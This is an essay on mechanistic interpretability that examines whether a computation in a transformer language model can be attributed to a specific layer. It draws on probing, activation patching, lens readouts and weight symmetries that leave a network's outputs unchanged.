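# Whether a computation in a deep network belongs to a particular layer

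## What it means to say that a layer computes something

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. Much of their work on language models ends in a localisation claim, which says that some computation takes place in a particular layer or range of layers. For example, *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) examines a 24-layer version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, as it answers a question about the capital of Poland. The paper attributes the step from "Poland" to "Warsaw" to one part of layer 19. These claims matter in practice because anyone who wants to correct a fact in a model or monitor a step in its processing has to decide where to intervene. However, "layer 19 computes the capital" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may not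 be evidence for the others.

### The transformer and its layers

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 splits "The capital of France is" into five tokens. An embedding table assigns each token a vector, a list of several hundred to tens of thousands of numbers, depending on the model. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. A matrix called the unembedding then converts the vector at the last token, "is", into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. If the model has learned that Paris is the capital of France, "Paris" receives a high logit.

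Each layer adds to the vectors it receives instead of replacing them, and the running total at each token position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and that every layer reads from and writes to. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this by reading part of the stream and adding its negative.

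A layer has two sublayers. The first is attention, which has several heads working in parallel. At the position of "is", each head assigns a weight to every token up to and including that one, transforms the vectors at those positions, and adds their weighted sum to the stream at "is". The second sublayer, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works at one position at a time, so only attention can bring information about "France" to the position where the model makes its prediction. The MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Golden Gate Bridge. Once attention has brought "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together at one token, an MLP can combine them into a feature for the landmark.

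Neither sublayer reads the stream directly. A normaliser first rescales it. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. RMSNorm, which newer models such as Llama 2 use, leaves out the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. According to Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, early transformers normalised the output of each block, while modern ones consistently normalise its input. This arrangement, known as pre-norm, gives the equation

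h_next = h + g(norm(h))

where h is the stream before the sublayer, g is the attention or MLP operation, and g(norm(h)) is what the sublayer adds. (For attention, h has to include the streams at earlier positions as well.) A layer applies the equation twice, and its update is the sum of the two additions. Over L layers the stream becomes

h_L = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + … + u_L

with h_0 the embedding and u_k the update of layer k.

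If we hold the divisor in the final normaliser fixed, the sum splits the logit for "Paris" into one term for the embedding and one for each update. But u_k depends on everything that earlier layers have added, so the term for layer 19 may be large because of what layer 10 computed. The normaliser also divides by the overall size of the stream, so an update of a given length has less effect on what later sublayers read when the stream is already large.

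### Four statements in one phrase

Suppose a researcher reports that layer k of a model computes the capital of France, and let X be the answer, "Paris". This claim could mean any of the following.

1. Information about X can be decoded at layer k. Some procedure, however elaborate, recovers "Paris" from the stream there.
2. X first becomes readable at layer k. A particular, limited reader, such as a linear classifier, recovers "Paris" from the stream after layer k and fails on the stream before it.
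3. The update of layer k produces X. The stream that enters the layer contains "France" and the request for a capital, and the layer's own addition supplies "Paris".
4. Later layers use X from layer k. The model's output depends on the "Paris" in the stream at that point, so that altering it there alters the output.

Decodability is the weakest of these, and taken alone it locates nothing. The reason is a standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality: no processing of a signal can add information about the thing it signals. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied it to BERT, a language model from Google. Let S be a sentence, T a property of it such as the part of speech of a word, and I(T; S) the mutual information between them, meaning the amount by which knowing S reduces uncertainty about T. BERT's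 vectors are a deterministic function of S, so

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)).

If no two sentences yield the same vectors, one can in principle recover S from its vectors, which gives the opposite inequality, so the two quantities are equal. Pimentel and colleagues consider this assumption mild because there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors, although they set aside the limited precision of real computers. The same reasoning applies to any layer whose vectors preserve the identity of the input.

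A decoder that includes a table of countries and capitals can find the capital of France from the embeddings, before any layer has run, because the prompt contains the word "France". Even a much simpler decoder can get part of the way. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reported that Paris − France + Italy gives Rome in word vectors learned without a transformer. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found an attention head in layer 9 of the smallest GPT-2 whose weights yield some correct capitals when applied to a country's raw embedding.

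The argument applies only to the stream at all positions together. The vector at "is" contains nothing about France until attention has run, so decodability at a single position can show that information has arrived from elsewhere. But it doesn't reliably show which layer mattered, because attention gives every earlier token some weight, however small, and in exact arithmetic the first layer may already leave a recoverable trace.

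Readability avoids this problem by limiting the reader. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes this precise with V-information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another to a reader who may use only predictors from a chosen family V. In the paper's example, an intercepted coded message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans but is useless to a reader who cannot break the code. Decrypting the message creates usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) adds that this is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because processing makes existing information easier to use without adding any. Layers can therefore make "Paris" more readable in the stream, and it is reasonable to ask where that happens, though the answer will depend on V. A reader that can find "Paris" only along one fixed direction may succeed several layers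 later than a reader that can learn its own direction.

When people say that a layer computes something, most probably mean production, which is harder to establish. In the Polish example, Merullo and colleagues found that the most likely next token, decoded from the stream, was "Poland" after layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onwards. It changed when the MLP of layer 19 added its output. They then saved that output and inserted it into runs on meaningless prompts, such as a repeating pattern of "table mug free China", and "Beijing" rose towards the top of the list. Across countries, the average rank of the correct capital improved from about tenth to third, and the capital came first in 21.3% of cases. This is good evidence that the saved vector does something like "replace a country with its capital". It is weaker evidence that layer 19 does this alone, because Merullo and colleagues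 apparently had to replace several MLP outputs at once to get the effect, and those of layers 18 to 23 worked well. They thought the model probably builds up the change over several layers.

A second study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, gives a different picture of the same 24-layer model. The prompts had the form "The capital of France is", with no worked example before the question. MLPs in layers 0, 1, 6 and 9 to 14 built up the representation at the token "France", and attention heads in layers 14 to 21 then extracted the capital from that token and promoted it at "is". On this account, much of the important computation happens at another position before layer 19. The two studies used different prompts and methods, so their findings do not strictly conflict, but they suggest quite different answers about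 where the model computes a capital. A model may also produce the same information more than once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* points out that a head cannot read information from an earlier token if it appears there only at a later layer, so the head may have to compute that information itself.

Whether later layers use a piece of information is a separate question from whether it can be decoded and which layer added it. A researcher may well be able to decode France's continent or its first letter from the stream at "is", even if neither has any influence on "Paris". Once "Paris" is in the stream, it normally stays there, and the output depends on it at every subsequent layer. Showing that later layers use "Paris" from layer 21 therefore doesn't rule out that it has been there since layer 19.

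### How researchers test the four statements

A probe is a small model, usually a classifier, that a researcher trains to predict some property from the network's internal vectors. A researcher might collect the stream at "is" after layer 12 for many prompts about capitals, train a linear classifier to name the capital, and test it on new wordings. Success supports the first statement, that "Paris" is decodable. Repeating this at every layer with the same type of classifier supports the second statement, but only for that type of classifier. Pimentel and colleagues argue that a researcher who wants to measure information should choose the most accurate probe available, however complex, but they acknowledge that ease of extraction is a separate question that badly needs a definition. Probes cannot support the third or fourth statement because, as Ferrando and colleagues note, an accurate probe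 does not show that the model uses what the probe finds.

Ablation removes a component's output or replaces it with a fixed value, such as zero or the component's average over many inputs. If the model stops answering "Paris" when a researcher ablates the update of layer 19, then the answer depends on that update. This supports a version of the fourth statement. The third statement also requires this dependence, but the dependence is not enough to establish it, because the update might have supplied something else that the answer requires, such as the fact that the question concerns capitals. The choice of replacement also matters, because a zero can push the stream outside the range that later layers normally receive. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, reports uneven results from zeroing the attention heads that select the language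 of an answer. The model fell back to English on German and French questions, but for Chinese some other part of the model also carried the language. Zeroing more heads broke the output altogether.

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one recorded on a different input. A researcher can run the model on "The capital of Poland is", save the stream at some layer and position, and insert it during a run on "The capital of France is". If the answer changes to "Warsaw", later layers use what that site contains, which is the fourth statement. But the site need not contain a capital. Replacing the embedding of "France" with that of "Poland" would have the same effect, because it changes the country. Patching a single update, or only one path out of it, comes closer to testing what a layer produces. Lv and colleagues replaced the outputs of individual heads with averages over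 other prompts and followed only the direct path to the final stream. Two heads, one in layer 9 and one in layer 10, contributed most to the correct capital.

The logit lens applies the model's final normaliser and unembedding to the stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers, and shows which tokens score highest. Merullo and colleagues obtained their sequence of "Poland" and "Warsaw" in this way. The method supports the second statement only for readout by the model's own output matrix. Lv and colleagues used it in the smallest GPT-2, which has twelve layers numbered from zero. They saw the country become noticeable at layer 9 and the capital overtake it at layer 10, even though the head they had found in layer 9 could already write capitals to the stream. The top token can therefore change at a later layer than the computation that leads to the change. A related technique,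 direct logit attribution, applies the unembedding to one component's output instead of the whole stream, so it provides some evidence for the third statement. Both techniques assume that intermediate layers represent "Paris" in the same form as the last layer does. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that representations drift from layer to layer even where it appears to work.

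### The question and three views

The dispute is chiefly about which layer produces a result. Some changes to a network's weights or structure, called rewrites, alter how neighbouring layers divide the work without changing the network's outputs. The question is whether "layer k computes X" has a determinate answer when such rewrites are possible. One view is that it does, because the layer is a fact about the trained network. A second view is that the outputs a network gives for its inputs do not determine the layer. A third is that the right answer is a range of layers, since a single feature may be spread over several. Each view combines claims from several works.

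## The case that the layer is a fact about the trained network

On the first view, a researcher who reports that layer 19 of GPT-2 turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" is describing one network, with the weights that training gave it. Anyone can test the report by changing what layer 19 adds to the residual stream and running the remaining layers, and the same change to the same run gives the same result every time. Someone may be able to build a second network that has identical outputs but does this step in layer 18. That would be a different network, so its existence would not make the claim about the original indeterminate.

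No single work makes the argument in quite this form, but several supply parts of it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) count an explanation as faithful only to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives for each layer match the model's own, so an explanation that only reproduces the outputs fails. They also note that researchers can intervene on a network at any point, as precisely as they like, and repeat the experiment exactly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) draws on interventionism, the position that causal relationships are best understood through what would change if someone altered part of a system. *Mechanistic?* (2024) defines mechanistic interpretability narrowly as the discovery of causal mechanisms in a model's intermediate representations, which excludes tests that look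 only at inputs and outputs. If this is what explaining a network means, two networks with the same outputs may need different explanations.

### Same answers by different steps

Two small circuits from Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the point. The input is two pairs of objects, and the task is to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both differ. Let a₁ to a₄ be binary inputs, and let x ↔ y equal 1 when x and y are the same and 0 otherwise. The first circuit computes

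b₁ = a₁ ↔ a₂, b₂ = a₃ ↔ a₄, output = b₁ ↔ b₂.

The second computes

d₁ = a₁ ↔ a₂, d₂ = (a₁ ↔ a₂) ↔ (a₃ ↔ a₄), output = d₂.

The two circuits give the same output on all sixteen inputs, but the first compares the two pairs at its last step, while the second compares them one step earlier and then only copies the result. We can see the difference by intervening, since flipping b₁ flips the first circuit's output but flipping d₁ leaves the second's unchanged. So "the last step compares the pairs" is true of the first circuit and false of the second, even though we couldn't distinguish the circuits by their inputs and outputs alone.

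Training can also lead to different methods for one task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add two numbers a and b modulo 59, so that the count returns to zero after 58. The networks placed the numbers around circles. Some then used what the paper calls the Clock algorithm, which adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates. Others used the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two points and works out which slice of the circle the midpoint falls in. For a candidate answer c and a frequency w, the two algorithms give these logits:

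Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Both formulas give the largest logit when c is the correct sum, but the Pizza logit also depends on how far apart a and b are. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in one network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%. So there was a fact about which method this network used. The example is less exact than the two circuits because the networks give the same answers but different logits. Each network also has only one layer, so the example concerns the steps of a computation and gives little evidence about which layer performs them.

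### Where a model gathers the language of a passage

*Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) provides a detailed recent example for large models. It examines how a language model brings something it has inferred, such as the language of a passage, to the position where it must give its answer. The information might already be at that position, with a gate that makes it readable when the task requires it, or attention might have to bring it there. Mazaheri takes no side on whether layers are facts about networks, and excludes any measure that would change under a rescaling of the stream that leaves the outputs unchanged.

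Each prompt contains a table that pairs four languages with letters, for example Japanese with K and Swedish with V, and then a three-sentence passage. Five types of prompt share this material and differ only in the final instruction. For a passage in Japanese they are:

| Prompt type | Task | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Write the next sentence | A continuation |
| Report | Name the language | Japanese |
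| Flexible | Give the letter for the passage's language | K |
| Control | Say whether the passage contains a question mark | No |
| Supplied | Treat the language as Swedish and give its letter | V |

The main model is Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers. It answered 94% of both the flexible and the control prompts correctly, so difficulty is unlikely to explain differences between them. A single linear probe recovered the language at the answer position in every prompt type Mazaheri tried it on, with accuracy from 57.5% for control to 80.8% for report, compared with 9% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The language is therefore decodable even when the task doesn't need it, and Mazaheri used the remaining experiments to test for more than decodability.

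They use the Jacobian lens, a readout that Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. Like the logit lens, it converts an intermediate stream into scores for tokens, but it first multiplies the stream at layer k by a matrix J_k. This matrix is the derivative of the final stream with respect to the stream at layer k, averaged over many texts. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the logit lens mainly estimates the next token, whereas the Jacobian lens describes how the current representation influences the model's outputs. The Jacobian lens works best in the middle of a network, roughly from 38% to 92% of the depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that it also favours some kinds of direction over others. A weak reading in an early layer therefore does not prove that the information is missing.

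By this readout, the passage's language ranked about 9 percentile points higher under the flexible prompt than under control. It also ranked about 5 points higher than under the supplied prompt, which requires the table but not the passage's language.

### Depth of the patch and depth of the readout

Mazaheri used activation patching to find out where the language arrives. The model reads a flexible prompt with a target passage. At a chosen layer, the experimenter replaces the stream at the answer position with the stream from a run on a donor passage in another language, then checks whether the donor's language rises in the readout.

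A patching experiment involves two layers, the one that receives the patch and the one where the experimenter looks for an effect. If the readout stays fixed at layer 46, a patch at layer 12 has to persist through more than thirty layers, and a patch at layer 42 only through a few. If the early patch leaves no trace, the donor's language may have been absent from the stream at layer 12, or it may have been present until later layers overwrote it. Overwriting is plausible because the patch leaves the target's passage intact, and later layers can still attend to it. Mazaheri reports finding a spurious starting point for the effect before separating the two depths. The main experiment therefore reads every patch three to five layers above where it enters, which measures whether the patch installs the language. A second experiment keeps the readout at layers 46 to 51 and measures whether the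 language persists until then.

The same ambiguity arises when an experiment measures the model's answer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) takes an activation from a run on a sentiment question and patches it into the same layer of a run on a multiple-choice knowledge question. The paper predicts that an early patch will leave the model enough layers to collect the valid options, and that a late one will make it reply with a sentiment label. If the model gives a valid option after an early patch, it may have recovered from the patch, or the patched activation may have carried nothing important.

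### The window and its edges

With the distance held short, the effect in Qwen3.6-27B was concentrated in the middle of the network. Mazaheri tested every third layer from 12 to 48. Patching the stream at layer 39 improved the rank of the donor's language by about 1.9 on a logarithmic scale, where one unit is a tenfold improvement. No patch below layer 36 improved it by more than about 0.06. Across four pairings of targets and donors, the effect at layer 39 was 25 to 38 times the largest effect below the window, and the lowest confidence bound on this ratio was 17. Measuring the effect with log-probabilities gave even higher ratios, but percentile rank, which compresses differences near the top, did not pick out the window. Patching the output of the attention sublayer at layer 39 had 85% as much effect as patching the whole stream, while patching the MLP output there had the opposite effect.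 This fits the idea that attention brings the language to the answer position.

A separate experiment tested the model's answers and did not use the lens. If the target passage is in Japanese and the donor's is in Swedish, a successful patch should make the model answer V, the letter for Swedish in the target's table. Mazaheri patched the last twelve tokens of the question and measured how often the model gave the predicted letter, minus the average rate for the other two wrong letters. A patch that simply broke the computation and left the model guessing would score about zero. The results for 150 pairs were as follows, with ranges over three pairings:

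| Patched layer | Effect on the answer | Accuracy on the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| 24–33 | None detected | 0.91–0.93 |
| 36 | +0.07 to +0.11 | 0.81 |
| 39 | +0.30 to +0.40 | 0.55 |
| 42 | +0.32 to +0.38 | 0.53 |
| 45 | +0.23 to +0.34 | 0.45 |
| 48–57 | +0.14 to +0.32 | 0.17–0.21 |

In the main pairing, the behavioural effect was +0.11 at layer 36 and +0.37 at layer 39. So it begins somewhere between layers 33 and 36, close to where the lens first shows a substantial effect.

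Mazaheri interprets the lower edge as the point below which a patch's effect does not survive to the readout. With the readout fixed at layers 46 to 51, a patch at layer 33 had no detectable effect, a patch at layer 36 had about half of the eventual maximum effect, and patches from layer 39 upwards had nearly all of it. Later layers may have recomputed the target's language from the passage, though Mazaheri presents this as an inference and does not test it successfully. The short-distance results suggest more simply that patches at layer 33 may have had little effect to begin with, since they had no reliable effect even a few layers later.

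At the upper edge, from layer 48, the patch started to destroy the computation. Accuracy fell to about a fifth, and the unrelated wrong letters appeared almost as often as expected by chance. The predicted letter still had an advantage, but this is poor evidence that the patch replaced the language and left everything else working.

The control prompt uses the same network and puts the passage in the same place, but its task does not need the language. If the window came only from the position of the readout, it should be equally sharp under both prompts. With the same donors, the effect at the peak was 30.3 times the largest effect below the window under the flexible prompt, but only 4.2 times under the control prompt. The attention output at layer 39 carried about 16 times as much under the flexible prompt as under the control prompt.

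### How far the result generalises

Mazaheri repeated the behavioural test on gemma-4-31B-it, a 62-layer model from another family. The effect was absent or unstable up to layer 34, and between +0.11 and +0.17 at layer 37. Layer 37 is 60% of the way through the network, which falls within the 56% to 66% range of the cells that Mazaheri treats as interpretable in Qwen3.6-27B. At layer 40 the effect jumped to between +0.55 and +0.65 while accuracy fell below 0.16, which Mazaheri attributes to wholesale copying of the donor's late computation. I doubt that the numbers alone support this reading, because accuracy on the original answer has to fall when a replacement succeeds.

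The published rates imply that the model output the predicted letter in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of trials and each unrelated letter in about a tenth. Copying the donor's finished answer would usually have given a different letter, because the donor had its own table. The upper edge in this model may therefore be somewhat above layer 37.

In a second task, the model tracks objects as they swap places. Patching the stream at layer 39 of Qwen3.6-27B again had a reliable effect, but the attention sublayers at layers 39 and 48 contributed comparable amounts. On the language task, layer 48's attention had contributed about a twenty-fifth as much as layer 39's. The division of work between layers can evidently depend on the task even when the weights are fixed.

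None of these experiments identifies a single layer. In the behavioural test, the ranking of layers 39, 42 and 45 changed from one pairing to another, and Mazaheri states that no pairing supports naming a peak. The choice of donors also mattered on the object-tracking task, where between 15 and 23 of 42 components had significant effects under any one pairing, but only 14 did under all four. An intervention may be exactly repeatable and still give a different result with another donor.

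A claim about the stream at a layer is also different from a claim about the layer's own update. In one comparison, patching the stream at layer 39 produced the predicted answer in 29 of 80 pairs, while patching only the attention output there did so in one. Replacing every attention and MLP output from layer 36 to layer 42 together had almost no effect on the answer, but the patched outputs may have been inconsistent with one another, so this does not show that they are irrelevant. The experiments give stronger evidence that the answer depends on what the stream contains by layer 39 than they do about which layers put it there. Mazaheri also could not trace the language back to any part of the passage, and leaves open the possibility that a gate controls how much information attention gathers.

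### Whether the description already fixes the answer

Critics of the first view can object that it assumes its conclusion. Describing the network "with its actual weights" already divides it into the layers its designers used to write it down. If researchers then intervene only on those layers, they will get answers in terms of layers.

The two circuits show how much a different division can change. Geiger and colleagues point out that we can define a new variable in the second circuit, d₁ ↔ d₂, which always equals b₂ in the first. The states of the two circuits then correspond one to one, and every intervention on the first corresponds to some operation on the second, though it may be a complicated one. To imitate fixing b₁, for example, we have to fix d₁ and also replace the rule that computes d₂. Geiger and colleagues accept this as a minimal sense in which the second circuit implements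 the first. In that sense, the circuits no longer differ in which step compares the pairs.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) studies maps that translate a network's hidden states into the states of an algorithm, so that interventions on one match interventions on the other. As Geiger and colleagues summarise its main theorem, with an unrestricted map, any large enough network that solves a task implements any algorithm for it, provided that the network's layers roughly preserve all the information they receive.

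Researchers also disagree about how to describe real networks. Zhong and colleagues attribute the multiplication in the Clock algorithm to attention, whereas *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) attributes it to the MLP. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes Clock and Pizza as two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm.

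Defenders of the first view can reply that some descriptions are better than others because they predict more. Geiger and colleagues argue that a map foreign to the way a network works is unlikely to predict its behaviour on new inputs, while one that uses the network's native parts may. They cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict whether a model will succeed on altered versions of a task, such as a price comparison in an unfamiliar currency. In a network trained on the task with two pairs, a rotation within a hidden layer was enough to reveal the first circuit. Such a rotation only changes the coordinates, so each step stays in the same layer. The maps that the theorem guarantees, by contrast, proved very hard to find in practice.

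Another, simpler reply is that describing a network in layers determines what kind of result an experiment can give, but not the result itself. Mazaheri's sweep could have shown the same effect at every depth, and it did show a much flatter profile under the control prompt. Someone who prefers another description still has to explain why a patch at layer 33 leaves the network's answer unchanged while a patch at layer 39 often changes it.

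This is a good defence of the claim that interventions on a trained network reveal something definite about it, but a weaker one of the individual layer as the right unit. Geiger and colleagues think that the appropriate restrictions on maps will vary with the system and the purpose of the explanation, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and goals. A description that treated layers 36 to 42 as one part might predict the effects of patching about as well as one that kept them separate.

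## The case that it is not, from rewrites that leave the output unchanged

The second view starts from the fact that many different networks compute the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the transformations that change a network's weights without changing its outputs, and attributes a significant part of the redundancy in large models to these transformations. If one of them could move the step that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" from layer 19 of GPT-2 to layer 18, a researcher who placed the step in layer 19 would be describing one of several sets of weights that compute the same function.

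The works that derive these rewrites mostly study training or probing, and none of them argues that the layer of a computation is indeterminate. Anyone arguing this has to build the case from their results, and the case depends on what each rewrite moves. A change of coordinates alters the numbers that express a layer's contents, like converting miles to kilometres, but every layer still performs the same step. Only a rewrite that moves computation between layers could make it false that layer 19 produces "Warsaw".

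### Chains of matrices

The simplest case is a network of two matrices with nothing between them, where each matrix counts as a layer. For any invertible matrix A,

W₂W₁ = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁),

so a network with the matrices AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹ has the same outputs as the original. Suppose that W₁ rotates the plane by 90 degrees and W₂ does nothing. If A rotates the plane back by 90 degrees, the new first matrix does nothing and the second performs the whole rotation. If A rotates it back by 45 degrees, each matrix performs half.

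A only changes the coordinates of the vector that passes from one matrix to the other. A rotation is also just a change of coordinates, so in a purely linear network the same rewrite moves the rotation to a different layer. The function the network computes is therefore no evidence that the first layer performs the rotation.

Most of this freedom disappears once a nonlinear function stands between the matrices. Take the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so that the network computes W₂ReLU(W₁x). If we replace W₁ with AW₁, a new second matrix can compensate for every possible hidden vector z only if some matrix B satisfies

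ReLU(Az) = B·ReLU(z).

Zhao and colleagues list two kinds of A that work, permutations and positive scalings. A short argument shows that nothing else does, apart from combinations of the two. When every entry of z is zero or negative, the right side is zero, so no row of A can contain a negative number. Now suppose that a row contained two positive numbers, in columns i and j. We could set the i-th entry of z to 1 and the rest to zero, then lower the j-th entry slightly below zero. The left side would change and the right side would not. Each row of A therefore has exactly one positive entry, and an invertible matrix of this form is a permutation combined with positive scalings. (A particular network may have extra freedoms, for instance if one of its units never becomes active.)

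A permutation renumbers the hidden units, and a scaling changes the scale on which we measure their activations, but neither moves a step of the computation to another layer. Other nonlinear functions allow different rewrites. With tanh, one can permute the hidden units and flip their signs. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, points out that the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that GPT-2 uses, does not allow scaling. In SwiGLU, a gated MLP common in newer models, one of the two input matrices acts linearly, so it can trade scale with the output matrix. In a transformer, all of these rewrites involve only the matrices of a single MLP, which belong to the same layer.

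### What a skip connection leaves free

A skip connection is the path that carries the residual stream past a layer. Suppose that we want to express the stream in rotated coordinates, so that h becomes Rh. The update u must then become Ru, because

Rh + Ru = R(h + u).

If the layer wrote its update with a different rotation S, the sum Rh + Su would mix two coordinate systems, and later layers could not undo this with a single rotation. The skip connections therefore require the same R in every layer, from the embedding to the unembedding.

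RMSNorm permits this rotation because it divides the stream by a multiple of its length, which a rotation leaves unchanged, so norm(Rh) = R·norm(h). Every matrix that reads from the stream has to undo the rotation, and every matrix that writes to the stream has to apply it:

W_read → W_read Rᵀ  and  W_write → R W_write.

*ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) gives the full rule for a transformer, taken from research on quantisation, a way of compressing models. One obstacle is that the normaliser's learned scale factors, or gains, do not commute with a rotation. However, the normaliser's output goes straight into matrices. If W is one of these matrices and D is the diagonal matrix of gains, then W(Dx) = (WD)x, so we can replace W with WD and set the gains to 1.

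LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) therefore allows only rotations that leave this direction fixed. We can remove the restriction by subtracting the mean from the embedding and from whatever each layer adds to the stream. The stream then always has a mean of zero, so LayerNorm is equivalent to RMSNorm.

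Gong and colleagues tested the rule on a small, randomly initialised transformer with about a million parameters, and measured the largest change in its next-token predictions. A shared rotation caused essentially no change with RMSNorm and a very small one with LayerNorm. Giving each matrix its own random rotation changed the predictions significantly.

There is further freedom inside each attention head. A head decides how much weight the token at position i gives to the token at position j by computing the score

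(W_Q x_i)ᵀ(W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)x_j,

where W_Q and W_K are its query and key matrices. Only the product W_QᵀW_K matters. We can multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix S as long as we multiply W_K by the inverse of Sᵀ. The matrices that determine what the head copies, W_V and W_O, also enter the computation only through their product, W_O W_V. François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, treat these freedoms separately from changes of basis in the stream. They allow only rotations for queries and keys because they apply the same matrix to both, whereas Zhao and colleagues allow any invertible matrix. Real models often have less freedom than this. Rotary position embeddings, for example, act on the queries and keys in a way that depends on a token's position, and François and Ravera note that mechanisms of this kind constrain the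 symmetry. According to Kim, simple trades of scale remain exact in models with RMSNorm and rotary embeddings.

Van Nierop counts the parameters that these symmetries make redundant. The total is 1,473,409 for the smallest GPT-2, or about 1.3% of the model. By his formula, 293,761 of them come from the shared rotation and the rest from symmetries within the heads, though he notes that there may be symmetries he has not found. But none of these changes moves a computation to another layer. After any of them, the same heads attend to the same tokens and the same MLP units become active.

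The result would be different without skip connections. Suppose layer 1 ends with a matrix W_out, layer 2 begins with a matrix W_in, and nothing stands between them. Layer 2 then receives its input only through the product W_in W_out, so we could store that product in layer 2 and delete W_out from layer 1. This would move work from layer 1 to layer 2, but only a linear step.

If there is an RMSNorm between the layers, we can move less of W_out into the next layer. Any square W_out can be written as RP, where R is a rotation or reflection and P only stretches space along perpendicular axes. Since norm(RPz) = R·norm(Pz), we can move R, but P has to stay. Gong and colleagues use the same fact to show that each layer of a network without skip connections can have its own rotation.

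With a skip connection, and ignoring the normaliser, layer 2 first computes W_in(h + W_out z). Absorbing W_out into W_in would also change the W_in h term, so the two matrices can't be merged. Van Nierop shows that inserting a matrix into each skip connection restores a separate rotation for every layer. These matrices translate between the layers' coordinate systems, and each layer still does the same work.

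### Rescaling the stream by depth

Mazaheri also derives a rewrite that multiplies the stream by a factor that varies with depth. Let h_k be the stream after layer k, and treat the whole layer as one operation F_k:

h_k = h_{k−1} + F_k(norm(h_{k−1})).

For any positive numbers a_k, Mazaheri builds a network that has the same outputs as the original but whose stream after layer k is a_k h_k.

1. Multiply the embedding by a₀, so that the stream starts at a₀h₀.
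2. Layer k now receives a_{k−1}h_{k−1}. Its normaliser removes the factor, so F_k computes the same update u_k as before.
3. Multiply the matrices with which layer k writes by a_{k−1}. The stream becomes a_{k−1}h_{k−1} + a_{k−1}u_k, which equals a_{k−1}h_k.
4. Multiply this whole sum, including the part that came through the skip connection, by a_k/a_{k−1}. The result is a_k h_k.

The final normaliser removes the last factor, so the logits do not change. Mazaheri checked this on Qwen3.5-9B, with a factor of 1 below layer 20 and a factor of 2 from layer 20 upwards. In 32-bit arithmetic no logit moved by more than 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, which is the size of a rounding error, but the same construction drifted by about 3% in a 16-bit format. Some quantities that researchers compute from the stream do change under this rescaling.

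The fourth step comes at a price. An ordinary skip connection adds the old stream with a coefficient of exactly 1, and it has no weight that could hold a_k/a_{k−1}. Mazaheri says plainly that the rewritten network does not have the same architecture, and does not claim that the original architecture could achieve the same effect. It is easy to see why it generally could not. Without the fourth step, layer k would have to add

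(a_k − a_{k−1})h_{k−1} + a_k u_k

to the stream it receives. The first term depends on the length of h_{k−1}, and the normaliser has removed the length before the layer reads anything. The term vanishes only when the two factors are equal, so an ordinary transformer allows one rescaling for the whole stream but not a different one at each depth.

Mazaheri's argument for excluding scale-dependent measures requires only that the two networks compute the same function. The rewrite supports the second view much less. Each F_k receives the same normalised input as before and produces the same result up to a constant factor, so the rewrite is another change of coordinates.

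### Empty and divided layers

If F_k always returns zero, then h_k = h_{k−1} and layer k does nothing. We can build such a layer by setting the output matrices of its attention and MLP to zero, along with any biases. If we insert one halfway up the 24-layer GPT-2, the number of every later layer goes up by one, so the MLP that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" in layer 19 is now in layer 20.

Measuring depth as a fraction of the whole network does not avoid the problem. Adding ten empty layers to the top of the 62-layer Gemma model would change the relative depth of Mazaheri's effect at layer 37 from 60% to 51%.

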